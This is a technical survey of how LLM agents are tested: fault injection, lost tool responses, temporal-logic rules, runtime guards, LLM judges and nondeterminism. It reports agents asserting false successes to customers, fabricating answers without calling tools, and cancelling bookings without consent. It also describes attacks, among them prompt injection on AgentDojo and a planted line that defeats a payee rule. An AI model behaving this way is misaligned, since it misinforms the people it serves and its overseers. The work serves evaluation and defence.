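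How serious the findings are depends on the assumed attacker. In 225 of ChainFuzzer's 365 cases, the test value came from the user. Malicious user input is a danger for an agent that a company offers to the public, but usually less so for one that runs on its owner's laptop, where an attack by the user would mostly harm the user.

These totals don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. ChainFuzzer rewrites a request until the agent reliably follows a risky chain, and then supplies a hostile value, so its 365 vulnerabilities, about 16% of the chains with a stable request, don't give a failure rate for ordinary tasks. U-Fuzz counts each unique failure once and favours inputs that produce new behaviour, so its 73 failures in 8,000 runs don't imply an error rate of about 1%.

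Wang and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use by running 633 real skills from public collections in 2,963 trials. In 25.1% of the trials, the agent followed one of the vulnerable paths they had identified. This measures exposure rather than harm, since a harmless skill can use the same path. Estimating how often an agent fails in practice would require a representative sample of its real tasks.

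## What does an agent do when a tool's answer is wrong, late or missing?

An agent can call the right tool at the right time and still go wrong because of what the tool returns. Testers look for this with fault injection, deliberately making a component fail or return a wrong answer to see how the rest of the system reacts. In experiments from 2026, agents noticed most error messages but accepted many wrong values that looked normal. A lost response is harder still to handle, because nothing in the conversation shows whether the action took effect.

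### Seven kinds of fault

| Fault | Booking example | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The lookup returns "access denied" | The error message |
| Timeout | The lookup takes too long | That no answer came in time |
| Malformed result | The price arrives under a different field name | A mismatch with the tool's description, if it compares the two |
| Plausible wrong value | The lookup returns a refund of $412 when the right amount is $312 | A normal result, which only other information can contradict |
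| Stale value | The lookup returns the flight the customer had before she rebooked | A normal result, perhaps with an old date |
| Duplicate delivery | The network delivers one booking request twice | Often a single success message |
| Lost response | The database cancels the reservation, but the answer disappears | The same timeout as if nothing had happened |

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) records symptoms and causes separately, because a failed call may come from a bad argument, an unavailable service or a malformed response that the agent didn't check. A tester who injects a fault knows the cause, but the agent has to work it out from the symptom.

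### The lost response

When the network loses the response to a successful `cancel_reservation` call, the message history shows only a timeout error. If the network had lost the request instead, the reservation would still be active and the history would contain exactly the same error. The agent has to choose its next step without knowing which of the two happened:

| Next step | If the database cancelled the reservation | If it didn't |
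|---|---|---|
| Call `cancel_reservation` again | The action may happen twice | The customer gets the cancellation she asked for |
| Tell her the cancellation succeeded | Correct | She still holds a booking that she thinks is gone |
| Tell her it failed | She may turn up for a flight she no longer has | Correct |
| Look up the reservation | The agent sees "cancelled" and tells her | The agent sees "active" and can try again |

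Only the lookup works in both columns. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes another mistake, undoing an action that may never have happened. For example, a runtime that refunds an invoice after an unconfirmed payment gives money away if the payment never went through.

Ordinary database systems have recovery protocols that eventually determine whether an operation took effect. Third-party tools usually have none, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides a way to find out. It might offer a status lookup or accept an idempotency key, which is an identifier the client sends with the original request and every retry. The key lets the tool recognize a repeated request and return the original result without acting again.

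A lookup isn't always enough by itself. If the first request is only slow, the agent may see "active" and call the function again, and then both requests arrive. A lost response to a new booking is also harder to resolve than a lost response to a cancellation, because it contained the reservation number. The agent would have to search the customer's bookings for one that matches.

A tester should therefore inject this fault in two versions, dropping the request in one and the response in the other. If the tests only dropped requests, an agent that always retries blindly would pass every one.

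### Preventing repeats and finding out what happened

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much a runtime can do about interrupted actions. The full version of the runtime works like this:

1. It refuses any action without valid authorization.
2. Before sending a request, it writes the action to a permanent ledger and marks it as in progress.
3. It sends the request with an idempotency key, which the target system checks.
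4. It saves evidence of the result and only then marks the action as complete.
5. After a crash, it looks for saved evidence and, if there is none, checks the target system. This step is called reconciliation.

Xu compared this runtime with three simpler ones that had no ledger of actions and no protection against repeats. In some trials the runtime crashed after the action had taken effect, and in others the same request arrived twice. Across 200 such trials, the full runtime never repeated an effect, while each of the simpler ones did so in 117.

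Xu then switched off only reconciliation. The runtime still never repeated an effect, but in all 100 known cases of a crash after the effect, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened. In the booking example, the airline would cancel the flight exactly once, but the agent couldn't reliably tell the customer whether it had been cancelled.

Xu could not confirm that the intended fault had occurred in the original lost-response trials, so those results count as unknown. A second set of trials, which also recorded each fault, gave similar results. After a lost or delayed response, each simpler runtime repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never repeated it.

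Whether a retry did damage depended on the operation. In the simpler runtimes, retries repeated the effect every time when adding an alert or updating a ticket, but never when changing a case's status, because the target first checked the old status. A cancellation function could protect against repeats in the same way, by refusing to cancel a reservation that is no longer active. But the agent might then read the refusal as a failed cancellation and tell the customer that the reservation wasn't cancelled.

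The protection slowed the full runtime to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one, measured in actions per second. When Xu caused evidence saving to fail, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it doesn't mark an action as complete without evidence.

This is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses from 24 constructed cases instead of running a live model, so the results describe the runtime and don't show what an agent would decide after a timeout. The target was a small database that Xu built to honour the idempotency key, and real tools may not honour it.

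### Workflows that fail although every call succeeds

A task can fail even when every tool works and every response arrives. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't refund. Checking each call separately would reveal no error, so a tester has to compare the final state of all the bookings with the budget.

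Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight anomalies of this kind. Three are the unsafe reactions to an unknown outcome: repeating the action, assuming that it succeeded and undoing it blindly. The other five can occur without any tool failing:

- An abandoned task leaves something behind, like the flight above.
- An action takes effect too early, as when a company sends a job offer and then denies the approval.
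- A lasting action depends on a temporary one, as when an agent sends invitations that name a room and another branch of the task then gives up the room.
- Two independent tasks change the same thing, and the result depends on which finishes last.
- An outsider responds to an action that the agent later undoes, such as a supplier who acts on a withdrawn offer.

A runtime could prevent more of these if tools declared how to undo an action or check its outcome. Trofimov and Novikov examined the declarations of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026. About 74% carried at least one of MCP's four standard annotations, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field. One of the annotations can mark a call as safe to repeat, but none provides an idempotency key, a status lookup or a way to undo the call.

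They read these declarations without calling any tool, so some tools may be safer than the declarations suggest. The catalogue comes from reasoning about possible sequences of events and doesn't show how often each anomaly occurs.

### Loud and quiet failures

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice tool faults. Six language models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Each faulty trial contained one of four kinds of fault. Three kinds were loud, meaning the tool returned an error message. In the fourth, quiet kind, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

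| Fault | Trials in which it occurred | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a separate fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 of 384 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 of 384 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 of 384 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 of 384 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three loud faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a result. A language model coded each reaction from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. The model's coding matched a person's in 86% of the trials they both judged.

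The baseline for the recovery rates in the last column is 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state. A recovery rate of about 60% is therefore within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan explains that no retry can restore a lost tool, but also states that later calls behaved normally after a fault.

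The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values can include runs in which the agent misinformed the customer, because the measure covers only the state of the environment. If a lookup gives the booking agent the wrong refund amount and the agent passes it on to the customer, the database is still correct and the run counts as recovered.

Two remedies didn't help. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they act, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered at about the same rate. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried only one wording on one pair of models.

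### A fault that never fires is not a pass

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, 384 of them fault-free by design. In 226 of the other 1,536, the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the tool that was set to fail. Kraishan excluded those 226, which left 1,694.

A trial in which the fault never occurs may end well, but it provides no evidence about how the agent handles the fault. Counting it as a pass can hide a real effect. The missing tool lowered recovery to 39.9% in the 273 trials where the fault occurred. If the other 111 trials had been counted as recoveries, the rate would have been 57%, close to the rates for the other faults, and the study's one clear effect on recovery would have almost disappeared.

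Excluding the trials in which the fault never fired can also distort the pass rate, since the agent's own choices determine which trials remain. An agent might avoid a fragile tool because it has a better plan or because it made up the answer. A test report should therefore give both the pass rate and the number of trials in which the fault fired.

### MCP-Injector and the effect of model size

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a fault injector that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. MCP-Injector handles each tool call in four steps:

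1. Observe: it reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. Decide: it selects a fault at random, using a stored seed and a list of how common each fault should be.
3. Act: it alters the server's answer, delays it, or returns an error or nothing at all.
4. Record: it logs what it did.

The injector can change a few characters in a tool's answer, replace whole words, return the wrong type of data or an error, wait 30 seconds, or never answer. A seventh setting passes everything through unchanged, to check that the injector itself causes no problems. Each fault can be permanent, one-time or intermittent.

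To choose a realistic mixture of faults, Iannillo and colleagues had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of MCP servers. In the resulting mixture, 71% of faults are explicit errors and 91% are permanent. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so the researchers treat the mixture as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday failure rates.

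The experiment tested every combination of 25 tasks, three agent frameworks, two models and three conditions (no injector, injector without faults, injector with faults) three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B had similar scores without faults, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score when faults were added. However, the estimated difference in that share ranged from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could be more robust. Both models also come from one family, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

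In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, the agent received no fault. Iannillo and colleagues kept these runs in their main analysis, which lowers the average drop from 67% to 60%. In 29 of the 55, the agent never called a tool. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A booking agent that did the same might report a cancellation without calling the airline's system.

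The silent fault doesn't reproduce the lost cancellation because MCP-Injector never forwards the request. Nothing changes in the outside system, so a blind retry can't duplicate anything. Testing for duplicates would require an operator that forwards the request and then discards the answer.

### Retrying without knowing what went wrong

The framework affected what agents did after a fault. In the framework that replans every round, the agent switched to a different tool after 68% of faults. In the other two, it most often stopped calling tools and wrote its answer. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never determined whether a fault was permanent. It usually treated its own arguments as the likely cause and tried again with a small change. In one run, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

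Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, offer evidence that diagnosing the fault is the main difficulty. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with faulty tools, all of which can still be solved, for example by retrying, switching tools or comparing sources. The best of 12 models solved 51%. Every model's most common first reaction to a failure was to call the same tool again, but retrying more often wasn't consistently associated with better or worse performance.

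Tian and colleagues then had five models retry a sample of 200 tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tool raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The larger gain shows how much a correct diagnosis helps, but an agent in ordinary use gets no such description, so a developer would have to supply the diagnosis another way. Clearer error messages might provide part of it.

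### What a fault-injection result proves

Suppose a test blocks a change to a reservation but returns "success", and the agent tells the customer that her flight has changed. The agent ignored the reservation's true state only if it had seen that state before it replied.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with this same fault and the same false statement to the customer. In one, the agent makes the statement and only then looks up the unchanged reservation. In the other, it looks up the reservation first and makes the statement anyway. If a result records only the fault and the outcome, the two runs look identical.

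SSCBench tests five models on four kinds of fault in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with 1,191 faulted runs in total. The agent could have discovered each fault in time through its normal tools, and each model had to solve a task without the fault before it faced the faulty version.

The suppressed reservation change produced the clearest results. In the main set of 141 runs, agents accepted the false success in 101. The published figures allow a breakdown by when the contradicting evidence reached the agent:

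| Contradicting evidence arrived | Runs | Accepted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first relied on or mentioned the change | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents accepted the false success 101 times, but only 17 of those cases support the claim that an agent disregarded evidence. In the other 84, the agent hadn't checked the reservation in time. DeepSeek-v4-pro never looked up the reservation after the faulty change and accepted the false success in all 30 runs. Gpt-5.6-luna saw the evidence first in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false success once.

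The remedy depends on whether the agent fails to check the reservation or sees the evidence and ignores it. If the agent doesn't check, the runtime can read the reservation back after every change and add the result to the history. This would do little for an agent that ignores evidence it has already seen. In a paired experiment, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised acceptance from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. However, He et al. caution against treating the breakdown by timing as cause and effect, because the agent itself decides whether to check.

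They also separate three things that testers often call recovery. Prevention means the agent never relies on the false result, revision means the agent relies on it but later stops asserting the false claim, and repair means someone corrects the outside system. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where it accepted the false success despite earlier evidence, it still maintained the claim.

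Even a quick correction doesn't change the flight, so a tester has to check the reservation itself before claiming that the error was repaired. To measure prevention, the tester has to know the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false result. The best automated method that He and colleagues tried found that step in only 51% of the relevant runs.

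## How does a test decide that a transition was unsafe?

A fuzzer can often tell that a network server has failed because it crashes. An agent that cancels a flight too early usually carries on and writes a polite reply, so the test needs another oracle. There are four main kinds, and each can detect only some unsafe transitions:

| Oracle | What it observes | Example for the booking agent | What it misses |
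|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Databases, files and accounts after the run | The reservation's status is "cancelled" | Whether the customer agreed first |
| Event-order rule | Messages and tool calls in order | A yes comes before the cancel call | Anything missing from the rule or the trace |
| Comparison of related runs | Differences between runs | Changing her "yes" to "no" changes the outcome | A mistake that all the runs share |
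| LLM judge | The text that the tester gives it | A language model reads the trace and the policy | Depends on the model, the prompt and the evidence |

### The confirmation rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), calls it the dominant specification language in the verification of LLM agents. The rule for the booking agent, in words, is that every cancellation must follow a confirmation for the same booking, with no withdrawal in between. Past-time temporal logic, which refers only to the present and the past, expresses it like this:

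G ∀b ( cancel(b) → ( ¬withdraw(b) S confirm(b) ) )

G means "at every point in the trace", ∀b means "for every booking b", and S means "since". The part after the arrow is true if the customer has confirmed the cancellation of b and has not withdrawn that confirmation since.

A program can check this without rereading the trace. For each booking it stores one value p, which starts as false, and updates it after every event i:

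pᵢ = confirmᵢ(b) ∨ ( ¬withdrawᵢ(b) ∧ pᵢ₋₁ )

A confirmation makes p true, a withdrawal makes it false, and any other event leaves it alone. A cancel call while p is false breaks the rule. These are three short traces for one booking, with the value of p after each event:

| Step | Correct | Premature | Confirmed, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks for a yes: false | Agent cancels: false, **violation** | Agent asks for a yes: false |
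| 2 | Customer confirms: true | Agent asks for a yes: false | Customer confirms: true |
| 3 | Agent cancels: true, allowed | Customer confirms: true | Agent asks which card to refund: true |
| 4 | | | Customer withdraws: false |
| 5 | | | Agent cancels: false, **violation** |

A final-state check that looks for the status "cancelled" passes all three traces. A careful tester would expect the third reservation to stay active and catch that fault. But no final-state check can distinguish the first two traces, because they leave identical databases.

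The rule would still allow a second cancel call for the same booking, because p stays true after the correct run. To forbid that, the program can set p back to false after each cancellation.

The check is exact only after a person or program has labelled the events, for example by deciding whether "OK, thanks" is a confirmation. TemporalGuard, a tool described in the formal-methods survey *SoK* (2026), also depends on labelling, because it translates messages into true-or-false statements before it checks rules about what happened earlier in the conversation.

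### How much a final-state check misses

τ-bench counts a run as successful largely on the basis of the final database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined τ-bench runs by three models and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. However, they counted misquoted policies and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions, so only some of these runs contain an unsafe transition. GPT-5 also did most of the scoring and was one of the three models under test, although the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand.

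*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar gap for τ²-bench. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Many of the violations were minor, and the most common was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. To count the unsafe transitions that a final-state check misses, a tester has to separate violations like that from skipped confirmations.

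### Order rules need traces that record consent

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general temporal rules, such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval", and checked them against recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. They used an existing program called MonPoly to check some of the runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

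The false alarms come mostly from the traces. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every deletion or payment, even legitimate ones. τ-bench requires its agents to ask for permission first, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user explicitly gives it before the agent changes any data.

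More specific rules did better. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited it to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, the figures fell to 70.0% and 24.0%. But an attacker can also write to the trace, and one planted line that made the attacker look like a known payee defeated the rule in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. This particular attack stopped working, with no loss of detection, when the rule counted a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made.

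The approval rule in that study uses the operator "once" where the booking rule uses "since". "Once" stays true forever after an approval, so a rule that uses it would pass the trace in which the customer confirms and then withdraws.

### Turning traces into automated assertions

Developers often inspect traces in monitoring tools, but Huo and colleagues note that they rarely turn what they check there into reusable tests. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do it:

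1. The runtime records each turn as one trace in the OpenTelemetry format, with a separate entry for each model call, tool call or memory access. A conversation ID links the turns.
2. A test sends prepared user messages to the agent. It can also replace some of the model's outputs with scripted ones to steer the conversation to a chosen state.
3. A helper class called `Expect` finds the relevant tool calls in the traces and compares them with the expected ones.
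4. The tests run automatically after every change to the agent, and a failed assertion stops the release.

In one case study, a driver gives an assistance agent a new phone number. The test passes if the traces include a call to `get_customer_information` and a call to `update_customer_information` with the new number. The test doesn't check the wording of the reply, so the developers can translate the driver's message into another language and keep the same assertions. In the second case study, the test checks the order of the agent's steps. An agent that diagnoses cloud failures must look up the system's architecture before it reads the logs, because different services produce similar error messages.

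If the booking agent cancelled before the user confirmed, the run would still pass a test that only checks whether the traces include `cancel_reservation` with the right number. To catch the error, the test has to join the turns by conversation ID, put messages and tool calls into one ordered list, and then apply the confirmation rule. Kohl and colleagues found their tests quick to run and useful for locating faults, but acknowledge that this evaluation is only qualitative. They don't compare development with and without such tests.

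### Blocking a call while the agent is in use

The same rule can also act as a guard in a working agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such guards. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and what to do if they all hold. A guard for the booking agent could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !has_open_confirmation
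enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the runtime executes a cancel call, AgentSpec runs `has_open_confirmation`, a function the developer writes. If it returns false, the runtime pauses and asks the user to approve or stop the call. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. AgentSpec has no "since" operator, so the function itself has to handle the logic for confirmations and withdrawals.

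Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. Without it, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, in up to 79% of cases. When they added AgentSpec, the robot carried out none, but its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a separate experiment with a coding agent, the researchers inspected the 333 programs that the rules had intercepted and judged 58 harmless. They wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so these results don't show how well such rules handle a danger that nobody anticipated.

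Detecting a violation in a recorded run does not show that blocking would have worked, because the agent might have tried another route. Kekatos and colleagues measured only detection and did not rerun the agents to see what would have happened after a block. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. A guard would therefore have had a chance to intervene in about 70% of those attacks.

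*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested agents with blocking switched on, using artificial procedures with simple arithmetic tools. When the runtime blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but let the agent insist, five of seven models followed the procedure better. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results of the three settings for four of the models because they had no chance to recover.

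A rule can block a call only if a program can check it before the call runs. The confirmation rule depends only on past events, so a program can apply it when the agent proposes a call. A rule that the agent must eventually tell the customer about the cancellation can't fail until the conversation ends, and Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules for a check afterwards. Developers can also monitor an agent in use without blocking each call, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of monitoring sequences of actions.

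A test that includes a guard should record both the attempted call and whether the runtime executed it. If an agent attempts ten forbidden cancellations and the guard blocks them all, the database ends in the same state as if the agent had never tried, but only the guard prevented the cancellations.

### Comparing related runs

Sometimes nobody can say exactly what the right output is, but it's clear how two outputs should relate. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. A tester could run the booking conversation three times:

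- In the original, the customer answers the confirmation question with "yes".
- In the second run, she says "yes, please do". The agent should still cancel.
- In the third run, she says "no". The reservation should stay active.

U-Fuzz applies the same idea to an agent's memory.

The choice of relation affects which mistakes a test can catch. An agent that always cancels without asking passes a test that compares only the two versions of "yes", because it makes the same mistake both times. Including the version with "no" would expose the mistake. An agent's outputs also vary, so a difference between two runs can be due to chance.

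### How often LLM judges are wrong

An LLM judge can assess questions that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether "fine, as long as I get my money back" is consent. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated refund desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by inserting one fault into each, so the right verdict was known for every run.

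One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault, such as a refund without the eligibility check, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge could not distinguish the two. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Recall, the share of faults that a judge flags, is therefore misleading unless the tester also reports how often the judge flags the correct versions of the same runs.

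When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the replies. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false. AgentEval's false-alarm rate of 3% to 7% similarly made its "failed" verdicts less reliable.

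Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared LLM judges with a program that checks four things: whether the agent called the right tools, whether it used the right arguments, whether the final state is correct, and whether the tool results support the values in the answer. The tools were simulators, so the program could recompute the correct results. The study found large differences:

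- Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% with a simple text comparison, 29.4% with a panel of three LLM judges and 5.6% with the program. It had mostly written plausible answers without running any tool.
- When Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, the program's error rate rose by 22.0 percentage points. The panel's rose by only 2.5.

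The judges compared each answer with a stored description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't include the correct temperature. The human annotators, who had the same descriptions, disagreed with the program in 18 cases. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of these and the humans in none. The results therefore reflect judging without the right evidence more than the best that an LLM judge can do. The study is also a single-author preprint, and Gurram developed the program partly while looking at the same data.

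A judge can also record a fault without the test failing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the automated release check failed none of the conversations. In a larger set of 220, the judge had written 114 notes about problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. It could score only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The release check didn't use these scores. A judge for the booking agent needs a separate category for a missing confirmation, and a bad score in that category has to fail the test.

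### When the verdict should be "inconclusive"

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the booking agent respects a customer's decision to withdraw her confirmation of a cancellation. If the agent correctly cancels the booking as soon as she confirms, her withdrawal arrives too late to test anything. The verdict should then be "inconclusive" rather than "pass", as it should be when an injected fault never fires.

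A formula can't make this distinction by itself. The confirmation rule applies only when the agent cancels, so a run without any cancellation satisfies it automatically. The test needs a second check for whether the run reached the target state:

| | Rule held | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Target state reached | Pass | Fail |
| Target state not reached | Inconclusive | Fail |

A test should also return an inconclusive verdict when evidence is missing. If a trace contains the tool calls but not the customer's messages, she may have agreed in a message that the trace left out. Gurram similarly excludes runs that ended in a service error and tasks whose wording doesn't determine a correct answer, such as those that give a date only as "tomorrow".

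An agent that never cancels anything can't break the confirmation rule, so the suite also needs ordinary cancellation tasks, where a missing call counts as a failure. Missing calls are common. *MANTRA* (2026) checked agents on 285 tasks with rules about required calls and their order, and 76% of the failed checks involved a call the agent never made.

### Deciding what the rule should be

A rule can be too strict as well as too weak. Mohammadi tried a rule that required the refund desk's tools to be used in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again and never read the policy, and it flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checks had passed. The scripted correct runs all used the same sequence, so they couldn't show whether the rule was too strict.

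Benchmarks contain similar mistakes. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to solve them. In Gurram's benchmark, the sequence of calls stored as correct contradicted the user's request in 38% of the tasks that the program could check. An agent that did what the user asked would have failed a test based on that sequence.

Suppose a customer opens with "Cancel reservation 501. I know I'll lose the fee, and you don't need to ask me again." The agent looks up the reservation and cancels it at once. The four-state model has no such transition, and the airline's policy as written requires the agent to list the details and get a yes first. Yet the customer has clearly agreed, and another question might only annoy her. The airline has to decide whether consent in advance is enough, because more test runs won't settle whether this is a fault. The tester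 can then count her first message as a confirmation or keep the rule as it is.

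## How many runs does a test need when the agent's behaviour varies?

A booking agent may ask for confirmation in one conversation and skip it in the next, even if the customer writes the same messages. One confirmed failure shows that the agent can make an unsafe transition, but a clean run is very little evidence that it can't. The number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare the fault is, how reliably the test reaches the right state, and whether the runs are independent. For a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, 149 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

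### Why the same test gives different results

| Source of variation | Example | How a tester can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random from likely candidates | Set the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the likeliest token |
| Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Two almost equally likely tokens swap places | Use software that always adds numbers in the same order |
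| Model updates | The provider changes the model behind an unchanged name | Request a fixed version and finish the test quickly |
| Tool data | A flight sells out between two runs | Use simulated tools with fixed answers |
| Timing | A lookup is slow and times out | Simulate the delays |
| Simulated customer | The model playing her writes "fine" instead of "yes" | Script her messages |
| Judge | An LLM judge passes a trace and later fails it | Use a rule that a program can check |

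Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this mainly to changes in server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. Other users' traffic can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

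The lab sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent, a similar near-tie between possible next tokens could determine whether it asks the customer a question or calls a tool.

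When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the software, and in a separate trial with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this approach. Testers who use a hosted model depend on the provider to adopt it. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0 at all.

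Variation between runs may be easier to control when the model runs on the tester's own hardware. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Patient, Different Order* that their locally run models were exactly reproducible at temperature 0.

To find out which source of variation is responsible, a tester can vary one and hold the others fixed. For example, scoring one stored trace ten times isolates the variation caused by the judge. Huo and colleagues warn that without this kind of control, developers may be unable to tell a defect from a sampling artefact or a temporary condition in the environment. *MemCode* (2026) reports that scores ranged over 0.84 percentage points across six repeats of a memory test at temperature 0. It lists several possible causes, including borderline decisions by the automatic judge, but the repeats don't separate them.

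### How much agents vary in practice

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so differences between runs came from the models.

Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Identical sequences score 1, and the average over all pairs was 0.87. The arguments of the calls overlapped less, at 0.69. In ten runs of a task, models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences.

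When tool sequences were more consistent, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when they were less consistent. Consistency of arguments had no clear relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. This is plausible for the wording of a search or the format of a date, but a booking agent that varies the reservation number could change the wrong booking. Consistent tool sequences don't establish safety either. The booking agent's correct and unsafe runs make the same three calls in the same order, so their similarity score is 1, the maximum.

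Differences in a tool call's arguments can matter a great deal when the call places a medical order. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated patient-record system. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these, it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28, the orders differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested.

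In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its scores would not have revealed the differences. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and the researchers don't claim that the rates apply to other agents. The rates also depend on the number of repeats, since more runs give more chances to see a difference.

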